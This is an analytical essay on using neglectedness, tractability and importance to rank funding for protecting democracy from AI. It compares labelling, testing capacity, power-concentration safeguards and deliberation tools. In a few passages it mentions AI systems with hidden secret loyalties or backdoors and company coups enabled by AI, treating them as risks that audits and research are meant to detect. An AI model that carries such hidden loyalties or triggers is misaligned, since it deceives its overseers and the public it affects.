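Kwa (2022) argues in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* that tractability rarely varies by a factor of a million. If it often did, a factor of 25 would mean little. He starts from a problem where doubling the resources would solve an expected 10 percent of it. If another problem were ten times as tractable, one doubling would solve it completely, and problems that easy are rare among those that are also important and neglected. If a problem were ten times less tractable, people would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, to solve the same 10 percent. Kwa thinks humanity could do better than that even on something as hard as starting a colony on Mars. If so, doubling the resources would solve an expected 1 to 100 percent of most problems that people seriously consider.

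His argument requires that returns be logarithmic, that the problem be solvable, and that there be some idea of how to begin. He quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming, who said that he and his colleagues at Bell Labs never worked on time travel or teleportation because "we do not have an attack". The same may be true of some worries about AI and democracy. It is hard to name a programme that would preserve citizens' bargaining power once AI did most of the work and policing, so doubling the money for that problem might solve far less than 1 percent of it.

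The hundredfold rule is also easy to abuse by broadening the problem. A charity that trains election officials to deal with deepfakes could redefine its problem as "protecting democracy everywhere". If the broader problem were 1,000 times as important, but the rule allowed tractability to fall by only a factor of 100, the same training would look ten times as valuable. The rule is safer for comparing problems of similar breadth.

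### When progress comes all at once

Some work achieves almost nothing until it is finished. *Against neglectedness* (Arepo, 2017) gives the examples of developing a vaccine and eliminating an infectious disease. If the job takes a fixed amount of work, the first hour contributes as much as the last, so returns do not diminish along the way.

In politics, returns may even increase. *Neglectedness is overrated* (2025) argues that each new protester can make a demonstration more powerful and attract more allies. Feng suggests that standards such as AI safety laws become more effective as more places adopt them.

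Thresholds can reverse the ranking of the two fields. Suppose each field is building one system that does no good until it is complete, and the two systems would be equally valuable. The smaller field has $20 million of the $200 million it needs, and the larger has $500 million of the $515 million it needs. If nobody else will contribute, a $20 million grant would complete the larger field's system but achieve nothing in the smaller field.

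This reversal depends on knowing the thresholds. Suppose the funder knows only that each system will cost between 1 and 100 times what its field has already spent, with every doubling equally likely. The grant then has a ln 2/ln 100 = 15 percent chance of completing the smaller field's system and a ln 1.04/ln 100 = 0.9 percent chance of completing the larger field's. The smaller field is again ahead by a factor of 18, because this kind of uncertainty about a threshold produces logarithmic returns on average. A comment on Kwa's essay describes the logarithmic curve as a prior for people who know little about a problem. It gives COVID vaccines as a case where people knew more, since raising the budget from $1 million to $2 million was obviously not going to vaccinate billions of people.

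The grant's value also depends on what other funders will do. If the smaller field will get $10 million a year anyway, the grant shortens the time needed to complete its system from 18 years to 16. If the larger field will get $250 million a year, it would reach its threshold in about three weeks without the grant.

| What the funder knows | $20 million in the smaller field | $20 million in the larger field |
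|---|---|---|
| Thresholds known, no other money coming | Nothing | System completed |
| Thresholds unknown, no other money coming | 15% chance of completion | 0.9% chance of completion |
| Thresholds known, other money coming | Completion two years sooner | Completion three weeks sooner |

The crowded field is therefore the better choice when a funder knows that the field is close to its goal and that no one else will provide the remaining money. A referendum campaign a week before the vote might meet both conditions.

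*Responding to various criticisms of the ITN framework* (2025) replies that the ratios are compatible with any curve because they apply the chain rule from calculus, so they give the right answer if someone enters the true slope at the field's current size. This defends the formula but not the common practice of looking up a field's budget and assuming that a smaller one is better.

### Fields with no staff or institutions

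In *A cause can be too neglected*, Šimčikas (2020) describes looking into two animal welfare problems that almost nobody was working on, the treatment of fish bred as bait and of rodents fed to pet snakes. He first thought this neglect was an advantage, then came to see it as a disadvantage too. Anyone who started would have no earlier research to build on and no experienced people to hire, and would have to persuade donors to care about a problem they had never heard of.

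A neglected area may also have no organisation to fund. A commenter on Kwa's essay looked into donating to work on adaptation to extreme heat but decided against it because they could not find any organisation doing it.

Šimčikas considers set-up costs only a minor argument against new causes, because exploring a cause can reveal how promising it is. A commenter replied that these costs already belong in tractability, since the first increase in resources would solve little of the problem. Šimčikas agreed, but pointed out that when nobody is working on a problem, any spending is an infinite percentage increase, so the ratios are undefined. 80,000 Hours avoids this by assuming that at least $1 million already goes to any problem, unless a thorough search shows otherwise.

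The size of a grant matters when a field has set-up costs. If starting work in a new field costs $2 million, a funder who divides $10 million equally among ten fields gives each $1 million, which is too little to start any of them. The funder could instead start one field and have $8 million left for the work. Expertise from elsewhere can reduce the set-up cost. For example, an election office that wanted to study chatbot errors would already know the voting rules.

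This seems to conflict with Cotton-Barratt's suggestion that returns may be unusually high early in a field, but he assumes that people are ready to start on the easiest problems, while Šimčikas describes what it takes to get ready. Returns might therefore be low at first, rise once a few competent organisations exist, and fall later as the easy problems run out. If so, the best field to fund is a small one that already has someone worth funding.

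### Problems that others avoid for good reason

A problem may receive little money because other funders considered it and decided it was hopeless. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* (sbehmer, 2018) begins with an extreme case in which all other funders are rational and share the donor's values. They would move money between fields until the next dollar did equal good in every field they funded. With logarithmic returns, the $500 million field would have 25 times the smaller field's budget because it was 25 times as promising. The smaller field would then have no advantage, and problems with no funding would be the worst ones to fund.

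Real funders are less consistent, so neglectedness is still informative, but less so than the returns curve implies. For example, if the larger field is five times as promising, the smaller field's advantage for the next dollar falls from 25-fold to 5-fold.

Neglect is a better sign of a good opportunity when the problem is neglected for some reason other than being hopeless. 80,000 Hours thinks society undervalues future generations, so someone who cares about them more than most people do should find good opportunities that others have left. Work on accountability may also be underfunded because its benefits are spread thinly. Everyone gains a little when an agency publishes its error rate, but nobody gains enough to pay for a campaign to make it do so. If a field is small because several competent groups tried and gave up, the next funder should find out what has changed since.

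### Counting crowdedness twice

Many people think of tractability as what an extra grant could achieve, which already includes neglectedness. In the logarithmic example, the next dollar achieves 25 times as much in the smaller field. Someone who calls this tractability and then multiplies by neglectedness counts the factor of 25 twice and concludes that the smaller field is 625 times as good. The ratios avoid this only because they define tractability as what is achieved per percentage increase in resources.

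Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their donations, has proposed a version that defines tractability as the share of a problem solved per extra dollar. Neglectedness then becomes one of several influences on tractability. Its researchers first rank problems by importance divided by current resources. Then, assuming the problems had equal funding, they consider what else makes progress easier or harder, such as political opposition or the need for many groups to coordinate. Finally, they judge whether these factors are big enough to overturn the ranking.

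Nuclear power, for example, gets less attention from climate campaigners than renewable energy but faces more public opposition. The Founders Pledge method requires someone to judge whether that opposition outweighs the neglect, so it cannot produce an automatic score. This makes its uncertainty easier to see. But its initial ranking still assumes diminishing returns, so it does not avoid the threshold problem.

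Critics also question the use of three ratios whose intermediate terms cancel. *Against neglectedness* compares including those terms to multiplying and dividing by the number of dragons in a fantasy novel. A commenter replied that the separate ratios are easier to estimate and compare than their product. This seems right for broad fields, because most people could guess what doubling the number of AI auditors would achieve better than they could guess what another $1,000 would. For a specific project with a budget and a plan, estimating the ratios separately adds little.

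### Leverage

MacAskill and colleagues offer an alternative that works whether or not returns diminish. They compare the progress that the next dollar would make with the average progress per dollar over the whole job:

progress from the next dollar = (*X*₀/*W*₀) × leverage.

Here *X*₀ is a complete solution and *W*₀ is the total work needed to reach it, so *X*₀/*W*₀ measures how easy the problem is overall. Leverage is the productivity of the next dollar divided by that of the average dollar. If a complete solution costs $1 billion, an average $1 million solves 0.1 percent of the problem. If the next $1 million would solve 0.3 percent, leverage is 3.

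For the benefit audits, leverage is always 1, since every audit is as useful as the average. Leverage can be below 1 in a field where the initial set-up is unfinished. It can also be high in a crowded field, for example when a court ruling makes an agency's records public and gives researchers easy new work.

Leverage is what people hope to learn from neglectedness, but it is harder to measure. The number of people working on a problem is easy to look up, but hardly anyone knows how much work a complete solution would take. Estimating the progress from the next $1 million also involves most of the work of estimating cost-effectiveness directly.

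### When to estimate cost-effectiveness directly

*Against neglectedness* argues that a funder learns much more from even a brief study of a problem than from the size of its budget. The essay objects to an 80,000 Hours profile that presented the US government's $8 billion a year of climate spending as an argument against working on climate change. A large budget is weak evidence that the money goes to the best projects, and a field where many people work on the wrong things may still have excellent opportunities.

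If a ranking based on neglectedness is typically wrong by a factor of 27 and a direct estimate from closer study by a factor of 3, the standard way of combining independent estimates gives the direct estimate nine times the weight. These error sizes are invented, but the direct estimate gets most of the weight whenever it is clearly more accurate.

80,000 Hours recommends direct estimates when there is good evidence on what different projects achieve and the projects share an outcome. If one group can correct a voter's wrong polling date for $2 and another needs $10, a donor should fund the first, even if it works in a more crowded field, as long as correcting the next voter's date will also cost $2. A funder could also directly assess the campaign chatbot experiment described earlier, because it has a known sample size and would answer a specific question.

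Political advocacy and original research are harder to assess this way. Nobody has a reliable cost per whistleblower law passed, and past campaigns took place under different governments. A funder may have little besides the three ratios here, but can still check whether the order of the fields changes when the problem's boundaries are changed or *η* is set to 0.375 instead of 1. If it does, the funder needs to look at specific projects before choosing.

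## Comparing interventions on AI and democracy

Suppose a funder has $1 million a year to protect democratic decisions from AI and is considering four kinds of work:

- detecting and labelling synthetic content in elections, including provenance records for real recordings
- technical capacity, meaning expert staff and testing for legislatures and regulators
- safeguards against power concentration, such as checking AI systems for secret loyalties and training them to follow the law
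- AI-assisted deliberation, such as mediators, opinion maps and summaries of consultations.

A rough comparison ranks safeguards first and labelling last. Labelling's last place is fairly secure, but safeguards could lose first place if an analyst counted more people as already working on the problem, and that change alone could be enough.

### Money and staff

The best funding figures are for government testing centres. The US centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That implies a British budget of around $80 million. IFP's figure of $15 million for the US centre includes a temporary loan.

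At IFP's rate of about $350,000 per person, the US centre could pay for roughly 29 to 43 people. The same rate would give the British institute about 230 people, but it has roughly 100, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Presumably it spends much of its budget on computing and outside research. Staff estimates based on budgets can therefore be wrong by a factor of two or more.

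When 80,000 Hours updated its profile in December 2025, it knew of "a few dozen people at a handful of organisations" working on safeguards, and fewer who did so full time. The only public grant round it knew of was worth $4 million, though more money was available privately. If "a few dozen" means 36 people and each costs as much as IFP assumes, the field spends $12.6 million a year with everyone working full time, or about $6 million if they average half time. The field may have grown since the update.

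| Intervention | Money per year | Staff | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling | $30–300 million | 150–1,500 | Assumed |
| Technical capacity: US centre | $10–15 million | 29–43 | Money reported, staff estimated |
| Technical capacity: British institute | About $80 million | About 100 | Staff reported, money calculated from the US budget |
| Technical capacity: legislatures and other regulators | $10–200 million | 50–1,000 | Assumed |
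| Safeguards | $5–20 million | A few dozen | Staff reported, money estimated |
| Deliberation | $10–100 million | 50–500 | Assumed |

The assumed staff numbers are costed at $200,000 per person. Labelling has a higher figure than deliberation because technology companies and commercial detection firms also work on it.

### Where to draw the boundary

80,000 Hours notes that many more people work against power concentration in general than against the AI-enabled kind, including people in governments, courts, universities and civil society, but it gives no number. Suppose 40 people specialise in AI-enabled power concentration and 40,000 others defend courts, elections and the press. Counting both groups makes the field about 1,000 times as large as counting only the specialists. This lowers the neglectedness score by 6 points on 80,000 Hours' scale, so the choice of whom to count could by itself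 reverse a 4-point lead in a ranking.

Neither count seems right. A judge who orders a defeated president to leave office is resisting a power grab whether or not AI made it possible, but the same judge does nothing to find a secret loyalty in a military AI system. One compromise is to count only the share *w* of the wider field's work that also helps with the AI problem:

effective workforce = 40 + *w* × 40,000.

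If *w* is 0.1 percent, the effective workforce is 80 people. At 1 percent it is 440, or 11 times the number of specialists, and at 10 percent it is 4,040. Nobody has measured *w*, but it is probably higher for a president who ignores an election result than for a company that hides a loyalty in its models, because courts and journalists have long experience with abuse by presidents.

Technical capacity has the same problem. For 2026, Congress gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US centre's parent agency, $55 million for AI research and measurement, of which $10 million was for the centre. An analyst could reasonably use either figure.

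Some work also belongs to two categories. Tests for backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular signal can trigger) add to a government's technical capacity and could help expose secret loyalties. IFP thinks many more people could work on this research before returns diminished much, since nobody yet knows how to do it well. A funder who likes both categories might start with this research.

### Spending on the other side

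A journalist who studies democratic reform has argued to effective altruists that citizen participation, including online assemblies, is neglected because so much more money goes into the social media algorithms that distort debate. The comparison may show that the problem is large, but not that the solution is neglected, because designing social media feeds doesn't use up opportunities to run citizens' assemblies.

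Heavy opposing spending can even make the next dollar less useful. Suppose reformers spend *R*, their opponents spend *O*, and the share of public debate that follows the reformers' approach is

*R*/(*R* + *O*).

If reformers have $10 million, the effect of another $1 million depends on what their opponents spend:

| Opposing spending | Reformers' share before | Gain from another $1 million |
|---|---|---|
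| $1 million | 91% | 0.8 percentage points |
| $10 million | 50% | 2.4 percentage points |
| $100 million | 9% | 0.8 percentage points |
| $10 billion | 0.1% | 0.01 percentage points |

The figures are invented. Real reformers might also avoid competing directly for attention, for example by persuading a legislature to hold a citizens' assembly. Most spending on social media algorithms aims to sell advertising, so counting all of it as opposition would exaggerate the contest. Opposing spending belongs under importance if it makes the problem larger and under tractability if it makes progress harder. To judge whether participatory reform is neglected, a funder has to count what people already spend on it.

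### Money that may arrive soon

A field's current budget can mislead funders if the field is about to grow. Anthropic went public in November 2026. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, and that the company plans to put 5 percent of its shares into a public benefit fund. The company also matches employees' gifts of shares. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, which means much of this money will arrive in 2027 at the earliest.

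The size of the increase is very uncertain. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, puts the philanthropic assets of Anthropic donors and the OpenAI Foundation at perhaps $400 billion. He considers it plausible that they will spend about 10 percent a year, which would be $40 billion. The political theorist Rob Reich replies that even wealthy people have tended to give only 1 or 1.5 percent a year. At that rate, they would give $4–6 billion a year.

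Donors can also get their tax deduction long before a charity gets the money. Donor-advised funds hold donations until the donor chooses a charity, and the law sets no minimum annual payout. Berger's impression is that these funds pay out around 20 percent a year on average. Reich points out that an average can hide donors who leave their money untouched for a lifetime.

Others are sceptical because earlier waves of wealth disappointed them. In *The Third Wave of American Philanthropy?*, Hughes-Smith (2026) would not rely on a popular estimate of $37–100 billion a year because of the record of the Giving Pledge, in which billionaires promise to donate most of their wealth. Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026) also expects the new money to change less than people hope.

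Even a small share would matter to a field as small as safeguards. If one dollar in a thousand went there, a field with $10 million a year would gain about $5 million at Reich's rate or $40 million at Berger's. If returns are logarithmic, the next dollar would do two-thirds as much good as it does now at Reich's rate, or one-fifth as much at Berger's. This is a reason to give early, but an early donor may be paying for work that somebody else would have funded a year later. Early grants are better spent on training people and finding out which safeguards work, because later donors could build on the results.

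Public funding may grow too. The administration's request would raise the US centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million, according to NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026). IFP gives a slightly lower figure for the same request. A draft bill from June would authorise $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, the website Tech Jacks Solutions reported, but the bill would only permit the spending, and Congress would still have to provide the money. The budget of the White House science office, however, has stayed at $8 million, the House Science Committee (2026) reported.

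### Who pays for the safeguards

Reich describes large-scale philanthropy as private money turned into public influence, and thinks citizens should scrutinise it like any other power. His concern is especially relevant here, because people who got rich from AI companies would be paying for checks on those companies. They might sincerely want the checks to work and still prefer the ones that burden their own company least.

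Berger sees a large gift as an extension of ordinary charitable giving. He adds that philanthropy can help people whom elections and markets leave out, such as malaria patients in poor countries, who cannot vote in the United States. That is a good argument for funding a vaccine but a less persuasive one for funding democratic safeguards, because many of the people those safeguards protect can vote.

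Reich proposes that donors pay for experiments and then ask the public, often through a legislature, to adopt the successful ones. This would suit AI-assisted deliberation, where a donor could fund trials without deciding which questions citizens discuss. It is harder to apply to testing. IFP supports the EPIC Act, a bill that would create a foundation through which industry and philanthropists could help fund NIST's work, including the US centre's. IFP wants public money to keep paying for the centre's core work, which would help, but companies would still contribute money to an organisation that tests their products.

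### Scarce people

Watney expects the main shortage to be people, especially grantmakers and policy entrepreneurs with good judgement. He was recruiting for his own team when he wrote this, so he had a reason to emphasise this shortage. But Kumar Garg, whose organisation matches funders with scientific projects, also told Pollard that philanthropic money is hard to spend well.

Counting only dollars makes two fields with equal funding look equally neglected, even if one can use more money than the other. Suppose every project needs $1 million and one experienced leader. A field with $10 million and 10 leaders cannot use another million until someone trains or recruits an eleventh. A field with $10 million and 30 leaders could immediately use another $20 million to start 20 more projects.

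Organisations can sometimes address the shortage in advance. GiveDirectly sends cash to poor households through mobile phones, so it secured investment this year to supply far more phones before any surge in donations. Similarly, a funder of safeguards could pay for a year's training in AI auditing before there are enough jobs for auditors.

The US testing centre is short of money, but it also needs stable leadership and independence. ABC News reports that one director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and that the centre has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more money and prominence. But a larger budget would do little for public debate if nobody outside government saw its test results.

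The bottleneck for AI-assisted deliberation is instead whether a government will act on an assembly's report, although more funding can make that report better.

### Projects that backfire

80,000 Hours warns that badly executed work on power concentration could make the problem worse. Publicising how a small group might take power could give that group ideas. It could also convince rivals they need to act first, or provoke opposition from people who expect to benefit.

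A safeguard can also shift power from one group to another. In her interview with Qureshi, Hadshar gives the example of audits for secret loyalties, which would make it harder for a company to stage a coup. But the audits would also prevent a well-meaning company from using a secret loyalty to disable its systems if a government tried to seize power with them.

Suppose a share *h* of projects backfire, and each of these does *m* times as much harm as a successful project does good. The average value of a project is then its value when successful multiplied by

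(1 − *h*) − *h* × *m*.

With *m* at 2, the multiplier is 0.7 if 10 percent of projects backfire and 0.1 if 30 percent do. It reaches zero when one in three projects backfires and is negative above that rate. Neglectedness cannot compensate for a negative multiplier, because an early project in a neglected field can have an unusually large effect, good or bad.

Other interventions carry this risk too. Watney fears that a scandal over the government's own use of AI could leave people opposed for years to building state capacity. A provenance scheme could lead viewers to dismiss genuine recordings that lack a signature. Funders can lower the risk by choosing work that is hard to misuse. 80,000 Hours thinks transparency measures and alignment audits are harder to misuse than detailed studies of how someone might seize power.

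### A rough comparison

The table gives a central guess for each input, with a range in brackets. Tractability is the percentage of the problem that doubling the resources would solve. The score is importance multiplied by tractability and divided by resources. Importance is in arbitrary units, so only the ratios between scores are meaningful.

| Intervention | Importance | Tractability (%) | Resources ($ million a year) | Years before it helps | Score |
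|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling | 3 (1–10) | 3 (1–10) | 100 (30–300) | 0.5–3 | 0.09 |
| Technical capacity | 30 (10–100) | 10 (3–30) | 150 (100–300) | 1–4 | 2 |
| Safeguards | 100 (10–1,000) | 1 (0.1–10) | 10 (5–20) | 1–10 | 10 |
| Deliberation | 10 (3–30) | 3 (1–10) | 30 (10–100) | 2–5 | 1 |

All the figures for importance, tractability and time are assumptions, as are the resource figures for labelling and deliberation. The resource figures for capacity and safeguards are partly based on reported numbers.

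Labelling scores low on importance because AI-generated ads had no clear effect on the midterms and officials corrected the New Hampshire robocall before the vote. It also scores low on tractability because labels did little to reduce persuasion in experiments. Deliberation tools work reasonably well in experiments, but governments often ignore participants' recommendations. Technical capacity is the most tractable of the four because a testing centre already knows how it would spend more money, and expert staff could help a government respond to many problems.

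Safeguards have the widest ranges. Losing political power could harm almost everyone for a very long time, but estimates of the danger depend on forecasts about AI that may be wrong. 80,000 Hours is unsure whether concentrated power would raise or lower other risks from AI, since a developer with no rivals would feel less pressure to cut corners on safety. It says the field is too new for anyone to know what works. The score for safeguards runs from 0.05 if every input is at the unfavourable end of its range, which is below the central score for labelling, to 2,000 if every input is at the favourable end.

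### Testing the rankings

| Change | Labelling | Capacity | Safeguards | Deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| Labelling is ten times as important | 0.9 | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| Safeguards are a tenth as tractable | 0.09 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Safeguards include 1% of the wider field's work | 0.09 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Safeguards get another $40 million a year | 0.09 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 30% of safeguard projects backfire, with *m* = 2 | 0.09 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
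| Transformative AI in 3 years | 0.07 | 1.2 | 9 | 0.2 |
| Transformative AI in 20 years | 0.09 | 2 | 3.3 | 1 |

Under the assumptions for the 3-year row, 80 percent of labelling work would help in time, along with 60 percent of capacity work, 30 percent of safeguards and 20 percent of deliberation. Safeguards are also three times as important in this row, because the danger would come while today's grants were still having an effect. In the 20-year row, all the work is ready in time, but safeguards are a third as important because later funders would have many more chances to act.

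Safeguards stay first on both timelines. They lose first place if any one of their inputs is ten times worse, if 1 percent of the wider field's work counts, or if 30 percent of projects backfire. In this example, the choice of which work to count matters more than the timeline, since it changes the score by a factor of 11, while moving from 3 years to 20 changes it by a factor of less than 3. A fair test would also count wider work for the other three interventions, which might restore some of the safeguards' lead. For example, journalists who expose fakes contribute to labelling, and ordinary civil servants add to a regulator's capacity.

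Capacity ranks first or second in every row, which makes it attractive to a funder who distrusts the guesses about safeguards. It would fall to third if its own importance or tractability were ten times lower. It scores only twice as high as deliberation in most rows, but six times as high if transformative AI is three years away, because few deliberation projects would be ready by then.

Labelling stays last after any single tenfold change. If it were ten times as important, its score would be 0.9, just below deliberation's 1. Two such changes together would move it up.

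Several inputs are likely to be wrong at once. If each of the three inputs is typically wrong by a factor of 3 and the errors are independent, the ratio between two scores is typically wrong by a factor of

3^√6 ≈ 15.

Safeguards score only 5 times as high as capacity, so the order of those two could easily be wrong. Their ranking above labelling is more secure, because capacity scores 22 times as high as labelling and safeguards about 110 times as high.

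### Funders, governments and careers

A funder can use these scores to decide which proposals to read first, but the scores are too rough for dividing a budget. Projects within a category can differ more than the categories differ from each other. For example, a cheap tool that lets local newspapers verify recordings in the week before an election might be worth funding even though labelling scores badly overall. For a safeguards proposal, the funder should ask who could misuse the results and whether a new donor is likely to pay for the same work next year.

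Neglectedness is less useful to a government, which is often the main funder and so determines how neglected the work is. Before giving the US centre another $10 million, Congress should ask what extra tests the money would buy and whether another agency could prevent more harm with it. Reich points out that public budgets are far larger than the biggest philanthropic sums under discussion, so a legislature could fund capacity without waiting for donors. Outside funding and a legislature's independent staff matter more for safeguards against the government itself, because officials have little reason to pay for work that limits their own power.

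The scores are only a partial guide to choosing a career because they measure the value of an extra dollar. If experienced people are scarce, a capable person may add far more than extra funding would. Personal fit also matters. Capacity scores twice as high as deliberation, but someone who would be three times as effective at running citizens' assemblies as at testing AI systems should probably run assemblies. 80,000 Hours says that few jobs deal directly with AI-enabled power concentration, although it thinks the work is probably the best option for people well placed to do it. Others could start in a testing centre or on a legislator's technical staff, where they would learn skills also needed for safeguards work.
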